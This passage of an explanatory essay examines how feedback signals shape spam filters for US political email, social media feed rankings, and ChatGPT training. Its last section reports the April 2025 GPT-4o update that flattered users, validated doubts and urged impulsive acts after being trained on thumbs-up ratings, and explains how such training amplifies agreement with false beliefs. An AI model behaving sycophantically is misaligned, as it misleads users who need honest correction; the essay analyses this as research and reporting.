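Moving mail out of the spam folder almost eliminated the effect of Gmail's shared default. Rejecting mail worked less well, since nearly 46 percent of Democratic mail still reached the inboxes of users who had rejected everything five times. Each action was tested on only four accounts, but the changes are too large to dismiss. Outlook hardly responded when users moved mail out of spam. Its spam rate fell by 5 percentage points for Democratic mail and 8.3 for Republican mail, so it kept filtering most of the mail that these users had repeatedly retrieved.

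To measure bias, the researchers divided the gap between the parties after each action by the gap in the untouched accounts. By this index, discarding every email halved Gmail's bias, from a gap of 59.4 points to 29.7. The gap shrank because Gmail was now filtering out far more Democratic mail. A filter that blocked every campaign would score a perfect zero, so the index is a poor guide to whether voters get the mail they want.

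None of the accounts behaved like a partisan, who would move one party's mail out of spam and mark the other's as spam. They also did far more work than most people would. Iqbal and colleagues doubt that many undecided voters would open their spam folders to correct the filter. Personal feedback could override Gmail's default in 2020, but a Republican supporter who never looked in the spam folder would have kept the default and might not have known that any mail was missing.

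### The pilot and the lawsuit

In 2022 Google tried exempting some campaigns from spam detection. Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation* dates the trial from 13 September 2022 to 31 January 2023 and required participants to authenticate their mail and offer one-click unsubscribing. As Word to the Wise's *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022) explains, only candidates' committees, party committees and leadership PACs could join. (A PAC, or political action committee, raises and spends money on elections.)

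Under the pilot, Gmail would ask recipients whether they wanted to keep getting a sender's mail. Android Central's *Gmail starts pilot program to exempt political emails from spam filter* quotes the Federal Election Commission, which regulates campaign finance, as saying that the mail would continue unless the user opted out. The pilot gave more weight to the recipient's choice and less to the filter's prediction, but it still treated people who didn't respond as if they had agreed to the mail.

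The RNC never signed up, according to Google. It sued the company in October 2022, claiming that Gmail had sent the committee's end-of-month appeals to spam for ten months in a row (Fortune, 2022). Google denied filtering by political affiliation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) reports that a federal judge, Daniel Calabretta, dismissed the case and called the allegation of bad faith "pure speculation". The Federal Election Commission also dismissed a Republican complaint about the filter.

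The RNC returned to court with more detail. According to Goldman, the RNC said the diversions stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more mail. It also said it wrote to people who had recently engaged with its messages, and that its spam rate was within the suggested limits according to Google's own data.

The timing is suggestive, but the low rate of spam complaints is weak evidence. Few people report a message that Gmail has already put in the spam folder, so a sender can have a low complaint rate because its mail goes there.

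On 16 January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the RNC on every claim. It held that the rules for common carriers, such as railways, which must serve all customers, were a poor fit for the relationship between an email provider and a sender. The negligent interference claim failed because the RNC had not shown a special relationship with Google, economic harm, or how Google had caused that harm. The judges added that a legal duty of care could deter useful spam filtering. The RNC had no standing under California's civil rights law because it sent mail to Gmail users but did not claim to be one or to have wanted to become one. The court also saw no basis for an injunction, because the problem had ended in October 2022 by the RNC's own account.

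The court could reach all of these conclusions without deciding whether Gmail had treated Republican mail fairly. The case also did not address what Google owes the subscribers who missed the mail, because the RNC sued on its own behalf.

### One link, many campaigns

In 2025 the dispute turned to donation links. Targeted Victory, a consulting firm with Republican clients, tested emails that were identical except that some linked to WinRed, the main online platform for Republican donations, and others to ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. Townhall reported the firm's claim that Gmail flagged the WinRed versions as dangerous and sent many of them to spam, while the ActBlue versions arrived normally.

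The claim reached the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law. On 28 August 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Google's chief executive that partisan treatment of comparable messages might break the law against unfair or deceptive practices. Google responded to such complaints in a statement to Axios, quoted by Townhall (2026), saying that its filters use signals such as users' spam reports and "apply equally to all senders". Even when applied equally, such filters will block more of one party's mail if users report it more often.

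Targeted Victory had an interest in the result, but its test was better designed than the matched comparison of 2020 because the emails differed only in their link. The test suggests that the link was the cause, but it doesn't show why Gmail treated the link as suspicious. Experts interviewed by the security journalist Krebs (2025) gave an explanation that did not involve politics.

Their evidence came from spam traps, email addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited mail. No one uses a trap to sign up for anything, so a sender who writes to one has probably copied the address or bought it in a list. Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that monitors traps, counted nearly four times as many hits from WinRed emails as from ActBlue emails in the last week of July 2025. SURBL, which publishes a blocklist of domains and internet addresses found in spam and phishing, saw a similar pattern. Its chief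 executive, Raymond Dijkxhoorn, told Krebs that the political content was irrelevant. He said that when he offered WinRed likely causes, it replied that SURBL was interfering in US elections.

The raw counts have a weakness. If two platforms' clients use equally bad lists, the one whose clients send more mail will hit more traps. ActBlue has far more donors than WinRed, which makes sheer volume an unlikely explanation here, but a rate per million emails would settle it. Dijkxhoorn was also defending his own product. And traps in July 2025 cannot explain what Gmail did in 2020. (Krebs describes the 2020 election study as a debunked one by political consultants. He is wrong about who wrote it, and Google's objections do not show that its measurements were mistaken.)

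The trap data and Targeted Victory's test are compatible. Careless senders could have damaged the reputation of WinRed's domain, and a filter that relied on that reputation would then be more likely to mark any email linking to the domain as spam. This would hurt a campaign that wrote only to people who had signed up, as well as its subscribers, because another campaign had used a bought list.

Google stopped using the blocklist on 15 September 2025. It may have concluded that the list was blocking too much wanted mail, or it may have given in to political pressure. Complaints continued. In March 2026 Townhall reported a test of 12,000 emails by a group called Inbox.GOP, in which 64 percent of Democratic mail and 46 percent of Republican mail reached the inbox. The test accounts opened and clicked on everything equally, which rules out differences in how the owners behaved, but other people's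 spam complaints or the senders' reputations could still have caused the gap.

### The cost of the diverted mail

*Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) describes a July 2026 study by Cameron Ellis of the University of Iowa and Lars Powell of the University of Alabama. From February to April 2025, when WinRed emails were missing the inbox only on Outlook, first-time WinRed donations fell 83 percent below normal. Between 30 June and 15 September, when Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo were all diverting the emails, they fell 75 percent below normal. The researchers estimated that the filtering prevented 142,126 first-time donations, at a cost of $117 million.

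That works out at about $823 for each missing donation. This is a lot for a first online gift, so the total probably includes a forecast of what new donors would have given later, which is less certain than a count of donations. Both figures also depend on how many first-time donations would have been normal in those months. The Blaze's *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (2026) reports that Google disputes the method. The article takes the Republican side but concedes that the study does not establish political bias as the cause.

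Some conservatives blame the senders. Erickson's *This is Disrespectful and Not Working* argues that consultants have worn out Republican donors by continuing to message people who ask them to stop. He cites Politico's count of about 1.5 million WinRed donors so far in the 2026 election cycle, down from 2.2 million at the same point in 2022, while ActBlue's total rose from 4.9 million to roughly 6.6 million. Donor exhaustion could explain a long decline, but it is a less likely reason for a 75 percent fall that coincides with a known filtering problem. The Blaze also says inbox placement recovered once Google dropped SURBL.

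The Republican case is most persuasive when it leaves out Google's motives. In *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*, Buzzetti acknowledges the usual defence, that the filters were reacting to how senders behaved. He objects that four mailbox providers decide whether a donation link reaches a supporter, and that campaigns have little leverage over them. Even if the providers are neutral, people who asked for a candidate's emails may lose them, without being told, because of a list someone else compiled.

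Google's defenders can reply that a filter has to protect people who never asked for the mail, and that it can't do so if senders can veto its methods. Outlook's and Yahoo's filters also leaned the opposite way in 2020, which makes a coordinated campaign against Republicans hard to believe. So far, Republicans have shown that the results were unequal and plausibly harmed some supporters, but not that Google intended this.

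### The Verified Sender Program

Google brought verification back on 8 September 2026, two months before the midterm elections. Candidates, parties and PACs can apply. They must register the domain they send from and pass SPF and DKIM checks, which help confirm that a message comes from the domain it names. According to Spam Resource (2026), a service called Campaign Verify checks senders' identities. Senders must also keep their spam rate, the percentage of their emails that users mark as spam, below 0.3 percent on average over 14 days. The Blaze's *Gmail is about to fill your inbox with political spam* (2026) says that Google may remove senders that exceed the limit or suspend them for seven days.

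Sources disagree about what senders get in return. The Philadelphia Inquirer, carrying a New York Times report, said campaigns would "more easily bypass" the spam filter, and Greenwood (2026), in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, used similar language. Cocito (2026), in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, written for a company that supplies software to Democratic campaigns, says the programme does not bypass the filter and is not a list of senders whom Gmail always lets through. CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* likewise finds no promise of a place in the primary inbox or an exemption from filtering.

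On its programme page, as quoted by The Blaze, Google offers to help committees "reliably deliver policy-compliant and non-abusive messages". That wording leaves Google free to filter what it considers abusive, so it fits Cocito's reading better than it fits the headlines. But campaigns would have little reason to enrol if doing so didn't improve delivery of their mail, and strategists in both parties expect much more of it to reach inboxes. Users can still unsubscribe, block a sender or report a message.

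The complaint limit is less strict than it looks because it measures complaints per email. Suppose a campaign emails 100,000 Gmail users every day. In 14 days it sends 1.4 million emails, so it can receive almost 4,200 spam reports and stay under 0.3 percent. If every annoyed recipient reports one email and then unsubscribes or gives up, about 4 percent of the list can complain without putting the campaign over the limit. A campaign that emails the same number of users once a week sends 200,000 emails in that time and reaches the limit at 600 reports, or 0.6 percent of its list. The daily sender can therefore annoy seven times as many people. The rule also counts everyone who stays silent as satisfied, the same assumption that caused trouble in Gmail's early training data.

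A spokesman for the Republicans' House campaign committee welcomed a chance to reach voters who follow its candidates. Democrats were divided. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, told the New York Times that Google was giving in to a false story about bias and creating a "VIP lane for campaigns". Some Democrats feared that the plan would help "scam PACs", which spend little of what they raise on campaigns, while others thought their party would gain because it is better at raising money online.

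The programme may at least produce better evidence. When more campaign mail reaches the inbox, more recipients can report it, so a low complaint rate is harder to attribute to the filter hiding the mail. Amanda Elliott, a Republican strategist, said that campaigns might now find out whether they had been suffering for their politics or for sending bad email. The midterms are the first large test, but to learn from them, researchers would need to compare enrolled and unenrolled campaigns with similar lists. Spam Resource would rather watch a whole campaign cycle before judging.

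### Whose reports should count

When a filter pools spam reports, some people's reports affect what others receive. For political mail, it matters a great deal whose reports count.

Opponents have the weakest claim. Someone who reports every email from a party he dislikes is using the button properly for his own inbox. But if his reports also lower the sender's reputation, he helps keep the party's emails from its supporters. In the comments under Krebs's article, one reader wondered whether a group could sign up for a campaign they disliked and mark its emails as spam, and another vowed to flag every Republican message from then on. These comments don't show that anyone has organized such an effort.

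Under the 0.3 percent rule, though, a small campaign would be an easy target. If it sends four emails in two weeks to 5,000 Gmail users, 16 opponents who sign up and report all four will put it over the limit on their own. Google could look for accounts that act together, as Ramachandran and colleagues did with spammers' stolen accounts, but sincere opponents who have never met would be harder to detect.

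Opponents can also distort the comparison between two campaigns without intending to. If supporters report 0.1 percent of the emails they get from their own side and opponents report 2 percent of the emails they get from the other side, a campaign whose list contains 5 percent opponents would have a spam rate of about 0.2 percent. A campaign whose list contains 20 percent opponents would have a rate of 0.48 percent. Supporters would be equally happy with both campaigns, but only the first would stay within Google's limit. The second campaign may be at fault for buying a bad list, or its opponents may have signed up to cause trouble, but the spam rate would be the same in either case.

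A provider could give more weight to complaints about an email when they come from people who usually disagree with each other, which is the idea behind bridging. To do this for campaign mail, it would first have to infer its users' politics from their behaviour, and many users would object to that more than to receiving the emails.

People who never signed up have a better claim to be heard, because their complaint is about the sender's conduct. Ines had this complaint against the bookmaker who bought her address. Spam traps detect the same conduct without any complaint. A trap has no reader and therefore no preference, so a blocklist that relies on traps enforces the rule that senders should write only to people who have asked. The rule is sensible and widely supported among people who fight spam. But when a filter enforces it by hiding all of a sender's mail, it also penalizes subscribers,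 who did nothing wrong and may want every message.

Subscribers' reports are the most relevant evidence about what another subscriber wants, but Gmail cannot always tell who subscribed. The campaign holds the sign-up records, and a campaign that buys addresses has an incentive to claim that their owners signed up. A provider could ask a sample of recipients whether they had signed up and whether they wanted the next email, much as Hotmail polled its volunteers. Their answers would distinguish people who never signed up from subscribers who have lost interest, which a spam rate cannot do.

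Even willing subscribers are an uncertain guide to what a filter should let through. In *Hook and Squeeze*, data4democracy combined federal donation records with the ages on voter registration lists and found that people who give in response to Democratic fundraising spam are overwhelmingly elderly. One 85-year-old in Ohio had made more than 7,800 donations, worth over $648,000, more than twice the estimated value of his home. A filter that learns from behaviour would treat such frequent responses as strong evidence that he wanted the emails.

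## Feedback buttons and engagement on social media feeds

Social media feeds, like Gmail's Priority Inbox, use people's behavior to infer what they want. They rely mostly on replies, shares and viewing time, and much less on buttons such as "not interested", so a user can explicitly reject a kind of content and still see it.

### How a feed ranks posts

A feed has to pick a few dozen posts from thousands, so it scores each one and shows those with the highest scores. X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its For You feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through the code with the help of AI, describes the steps. The system first gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model predicts about sixty things this particular user might do, such as like it, reply, copy the link, mute the author, press "not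 interested" or report it. It also predicts how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. The system then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a prediction and each w is its weight. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20, each second of viewing 0.004, and a report −234. Social Media Today, drawing on a Business Insider article, gives the same figures for replies and copied links.

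The formula applies these weights to predictions about one viewer and does not count what other people have done. People who saw the numbers were therefore wrong to claim that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5 = 468). If Ruth has a 10 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.05 to her score for that post and the chance of a report subtracts 0.234. Reports are so rare that they would hardly affect the ranking without a large weight.

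The system then adjusts the scores in several ways. For example, it multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75 and marks down each further post by the same author more heavily, so that one account can't fill the feed.

Feedback alone cannot determine the weights, just as labels could not determine a spam filter's threshold. A company can run experiments to find the weights that keep people on the platform longest, but it must first decide that it wants to increase time on the platform. Twitter first published its weights in 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed the high weight on predicted negative feedback because it let users improve their feeds by rejecting posts. How much they can improve their feeds depends on the other terms in the sum.

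### How engagement can outweigh a rejection

Paul, who thinks nobody should get gambling promotions, often replies to bookmakers' posts to tell them so. One day he presses "not interested" on one of these posts. The next day, the feed ranks another bookmaker's post against one about gardening. The table uses X's weights for likes, replies and viewing time, but the predictions and the weight of −10 for "not interested" are invented. Each prediction's contribution to the score is in brackets.

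| Prediction | Weight | Betting post, without his rejection | Betting post, after his rejection | Gardening post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% (0.01) | 2% (0.01) | 10% (0.05) |
| Reply | 5 | 4% (0.20) | 4% (0.20) | 1% (0.05) |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 40 (0.16) | 40 (0.16) | 10 (0.04) |
| "Not interested" | −10 | 1% (−0.10) | 2% (−0.20) | 0.5% (−0.05) |
| **Score** | | **0.27** | **0.17** | **0.09** |

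Paul's click doubles the predicted chance that he will reject the next betting post, and the post's score falls by more than a third. The betting post still scores nearly twice as high as the gardening post. The predicted chance of rejection would have to exceed 2.8 percent for the gardening post to rank first. The betting post scores above zero only because of the predicted reply, and the formula gives an angry reply the same value as a friendly one.

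Ziv Epstein and colleagues found signs of this pattern on X. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and collected each user's For You feed and feed of followed accounts, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). They also surveyed the users about 19 values, from humility to hedonism, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Posts from followed accounts tended to reflect a user's values, while posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them.

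Replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, but replying was how users engaged with posts that went against their values. The algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from more common actions. The effect was stronger among Democrats. Epstein did not know whether that was because X has more right-wing posts or because Democrats argue more with posts they dislike. The study was observational, so it could not isolate the cause.

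X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely accepted the diagnosis. He said that the reply predictor had been the biggest contributor to rage bait, and that X had since given friends' posts a "15x boost", which cut rage bait by an order of magnitude. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the author and the reader follow each other, quadrupling it. This pushes friends' posts above strangers' but leaves the reward for an angry reply to a stranger unchanged. Paul's betting post would keep its score of 0.17 but compete with higher-scoring posts from friends.

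### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

The best experiment on whether rejecting recommendations works is four years old. For *Does This Button Work?*, Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers to install a browser extension that collected data on almost 568 million videos YouTube recommended to them.

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes how the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers to groups. In each of four groups, the button sent YouTube a different one of the site's own signals: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In the control group it sent nothing, which showed how often YouTube would have recommended similar videos anyway. Research assistants then reviewed about 40,000 pairs, each consisting of a rejected video and a later recommendation,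 and marked a pair as a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar.

Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?* (2022) gives the rates for each group, and Gizmodo gives the share of bad recommendations each signal prevented compared with the control group.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations among reviewed pairs | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
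| None | 39% | – |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

The 39 percent comes from a sample with far more similar pairs than usual, because Mozilla used an early similarity model to choose which pairs to review. It therefore overstates how often YouTube recommended videos like those people had rejected. Across all recommendations, Mozilla's model put the control group's rate at about 2.3 percent. The differences between groups are more informative than the 39 percent figure.

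Removing a video from the watch history worked better than disliking it. Mozilla could not see how YouTube processes either signal, but one possible explanation is that a disliked video stays in the watch history as evidence of interest. Asking YouTube not to recommend a channel, the most specific instruction, was also unreliable. The channel's share of later recommendations fell from about 0.4 percent to 0.1 percent, when users might have expected zero.

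In a statement that 9to5Google quotes, YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. It also said that Mozilla had not taken into account how the system works. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, YouTube's position was that the controls apply to a particular video or channel.

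That objection to how Mozilla measured failure is fair, because the research assistants judged whether two videos were similar, not whether the volunteer wanted the second one. In one example, somebody rejected live webcam footage from Ukraine and later got a video about the removal of dead Russian soldiers. That person may have wanted no more war footage, or may just have found the webcams dull. The experiment gives good evidence that the buttons had little effect on similar recommendations, but weaker evidence about how many of those recommendations were unwanted.

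YouTube's defence does little for users who expected the buttons to do more than it intended, and there were probably many of them. Mozilla surveyed 2,757 participants and found that people felt the controls did not change their recommendations at all. The volunteers were not a representative sample. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between groups, but the effects could be a different size for ordinary users. Tubefilter also points out that Mozilla's Firefox browser competes with Google's Chrome.

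Mozilla also tested whether people give so little feedback because it is inconvenient. YouTube's controls took at least two clicks from a recommendation, while the extension's button took one. Volunteers with the button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those without it. That difference was not statistically significant, because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback. Among people who gave feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. A company that treats silence as satisfaction may therefore be counting dissatisfied people who found the controls too inconvenient to use.

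### Written requests

A typed request can show whether a user objects to one video, its channel or the whole topic, which is unclear from a click on the video. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a control called Your Algorithm for Reels, the app's short videos. It opens with an AI-generated summary of the topics that shape the user's recommendations, and the user can then type topics to see more or less of. Instagram extended the control to its Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. Some recommended posts now carry a label such as "From Running", which shows the interest behind the recommendation.

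Meta's *User Control* lists a similar feature called "Dear Algo", along with custom feeds on Threads that show posts about topics or from people the user chooses. Search Engine Land compares Instagram's tool with TikTok's earlier Manage Topics and describes TikTok's controls as broader.

Instagram's announcement explains how to make a request but not how much it affects the feed. Ruth could type "less gambling" and then watch every remaining betting video to the end, and the system would have to weigh her request against her viewing. Researchers could use Mozilla's design to test the effect of requests. They could pass on the typed requests of some volunteers, withhold those of others, and count the gambling videos each group received a month later. They would also need to ask the volunteers which videos they minded.

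Instagram has a commercial reason not to let requests override behaviour completely. Social Media Today's *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English speaking users* notes that recommended Reels have driven the app's gains in engagement, so users who choose their own topics might watch less. It also predicts that most people will never use the control, in which case the default ranking matters more.

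In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set the values they wanted their Twitter feed to express, a language model labelled each post for those values, and the system re-ranked the feed to match. The new order was uncorrelated with the engagement-based one. The re-ranked feeds expressed the chosen values more strongly, but this is partly built into the method, because the researchers used the language model's labels both to rank the posts and to measure the change.

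Some preferences are hard to express as a list of topics. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged their news feeds as a whole, weighing the balance of perspectives and trading off trustworthiness against relevance. Someone who wants both sides represented by knowledgeable people could not express that by asking for "more politics" or "less politics".

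### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared three ways of ordering tweets for the same users. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-based timeline without showing them to the person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, saying what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, whether they wanted to see tweets like it and, if it was political, whether it was hostile to the other side.

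The researchers report the differences in standard deviations, which measure how much tweets in the chronological timeline vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Compared with chronological order, engagement ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility to a political opponent (0.24). The tweets it selected also left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17). Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75.

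Twitter's own experiments had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, but users barely preferred it to the chronological timeline. They rated its tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06) but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18).

The researchers then built a third timeline for each participant. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. Compared with the engagement timeline, these tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile, and they made readers happier. The researchers could not determine how satisfying such a feed would be in practice, because they used the satisfaction ratings to choose the tweets. A live feed would have to predict those ratings, and most users never supply any.

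The drawback of this calmer timeline is that nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Readers choosing tweet by tweet left attacks on the other side about as common as before. Readers' feelings about either party did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

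The finding weakens the idea that engagement algorithms only exploit impulses that people would reject on reflection, because some of the bias also appeared in users' considered answers. But the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by an engagement algorithm, and a larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that readers would have welcomed. Milli and colleagues also tried a variant that kept the users' scores but ranked less hostile tweets higher when scores were tied. That version greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more of their own side. Many tweets must have had equal scores for this to work, so a platform could apply a public standard where users had expressed no preference, without overruling any of them.

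The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study examined the algorithm at only one point in time. The algorithm has since changed, but the more recent value study suggests that a gap between what users engage with and what they say they want persisted after Twitter became X.

### Feeds that change what people want

A feed can change a user's preferences, whereas the methods so far treat them as something to discover. Suppose that before Ruth took up betting, she watched half of the gardening clips she saw and 30 percent of the betting clips. Each betting clip the feed showed her raised her chance of watching the next one by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 90 percent, while her interest in gardening stayed the same. Ten gardening clips would get five views on average. Ten betting clips would get 6.9, because her chance of watching would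 rise from 30 to 90 percent over the first seven clips and then stay there.

A system that maximises only the next view will show Ruth gardening clips. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn the highest total reward. If the reward is views over all ten clips, a system trained this way can learn to show her betting clips without being told to change her tastes, because changing them gets more views.

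*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way to catch such effects before a company deploys a system. The researchers train a model to predict how users' preferences would change under a given recommender. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, they also need a choice model, an assumption about how preferences produce clicks. They then evaluate the recommendations using preferences they consider safer to rely on, such as those the user started with or those the user would have developed from random recommendations.

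By Ruth's starting preferences, the ten betting clips are worth only 3 views, while the gardening clips are still worth 5. The betting strategy looks better only when the feed scores it by the tastes that the strategy created. The researchers propose penalising unwanted shifts during training. In Ruth's case, a penalty of 3.9 would lower betting's score from 6.9 to 3, below gardening's 5, so the system would choose gardening.

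In their simulations, penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than unpenalised ones. The estimates also ranked the systems in the same order as calculations that used the simulation's true preferences. This check isn't possible with real users, because their true preferences aren't known. The researchers suggest testing whether the model predicts behaviour accurately, but two different accounts of what Ruth wants could predict the same clicks.

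Deciding which changes in preferences are bad is a harder problem. Someone who comes to love opera through recommendations has also moved away from their starting preferences, and few people would want a system to prevent that. Comparing the change with what random recommendations would have produced allows for some discovery, but a random feed is not an especially natural baseline. Designers have to decide which influences are acceptable, and they can't settle this by measuring users' current satisfaction, because the feed can change that too.

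Evidence from real platforms is mixed. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changes to the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on political polarization over periods of up to three months. Those experiments could not measure how an algorithm changes what people post. Party loyalty may also be much harder to change than a taste for short videos.

A feed can also distort the engagement data it learns from without changing anyone's preferences. If Paul sees more betting posts, he has more chances to reply angrily, and his recorded engagement will grow even though his opinion of gambling has not changed. Switching to chronological order would not necessarily undo the distortion, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them.

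### What a satisfying feed leaves undecided

Even if a feed gave each user exactly what that user would choose after careful thought, the people attacked in its posts would still have no say, because a reader's rating records only the post's effect on that reader. In the Twitter experiment, a timeline that readers approved of tweet by tweet contained about as much hostility to their opponents as before.

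People have views about such effects. Milli and colleagues cite a survey in which American adults said that platforms amplify hostile content and should not. Someone can hold this collective norm and still enjoy hostile posts. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* also had concerns about what other people should see, which a "not interested" button cannot record.

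A feed also distributes attention among authors. X's code can lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth place in a user's feed, if fewer than 1,000 people have seen the post. Readers' feedback may show whether they like these posts, but it cannot establish how much attention newcomers deserve at the expense of established accounts.

YouTube's refusal to filter out whole viewpoints is another decision of this kind. The company limits the effect of one person's rejection because it fears echo chambers. The Twitter experiment gives this argument some support, since readers who were shown what they wanted saw less from their opponents. But the argument applies poorly to horror clips or war footage, which viewers reject to avoid distress rather than disagreement. It also suits YouTube, which benefits from having more videos to recommend.

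Governments can also impose rules. X's code includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with electoral law, but treats posts from accounts the user follows differently. The general visibility rules also apply 26 fewer checks to a post if the reader follows its author. X may therefore keep a post out of strangers' recommendations but still show it to the author's followers, much as a spam filter can block a newsletter for everyone except its subscribers. This doesn't settle who should write the rules for what strangers see.

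If Paul types "less gambling" and the feed stops showing him bookmakers' posts, Ruth will still see them. He will also stop replying to them, so other readers will no longer see his objections.

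## Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can rate an answer thumbs up or thumbs down. In April 2025 ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, added a reward based on these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind the service's default personality. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people.

Researchers call this failure sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, meaning endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction or resistance. Under this definition, a chatbot that agrees with a correct statement is not sycophantic, even if its agreement pleases the user.

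### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its models. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

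The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not support this with an experiment, such as training the same model without the ratings. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, described thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings' influence grew in April.

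Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared sets of prompts. The company also gave it to a small number of users, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the model because users had responded well.

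Those signals were a weak check on the training, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, even if it earns them by flattery.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version complimented users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

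OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. In its first post, OpenAI also said it planned to base training more heavily on long-term satisfaction.

### Why pooled approval favours agreement

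Suppose Ruth asks ChatGPT about her plan to win back her gambling losses by doubling her bet each time she loses. She gives a thumbs-up to an answer that calls the plan disciplined, and would have given a thumbs-down to one explaining how quickly she could run out of money. Paul asks whether the government should ban gambling promotions, and he likes an answer that says yes.

Ruth's and Paul's labels on gambling mail would largely cancel out in a shared spam filter, but their ratings of ChatGPT don't, because both reward the model for agreeing with the person who asked. Pooling the ratings therefore makes the chatbot more agreeable for everyone, including Greta, who has never rated an answer. OpenAI, which was serving 500 million people a week, acknowledged that a single default could not suit them all. An email provider can avoid this problem by applying Omar's spam report only to his own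 inbox.

Omar also knows best whether he wants a newsletter. But Ruth asked about her plan because she didn't know whether it would work, so her approval is poor evidence that the answer was right.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training can magnify a small bias towards agreement. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's false belief earns one reward and every answer that corrects it earns another. Their result then reduces to:

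odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(β × gap)

The gap is the extra reward for agreeing, and β measures how strongly the training favours high-reward answers. If a model agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time and the gap is 1, training with β = 1 raises the rate to 40 percent, and β = 2 raises it to 65 percent. If correcting the belief earns more reward, the gap is negative and agreement falls. The formula also implies that a model that never agreed with the false belief would not start, because this kind of training only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give.

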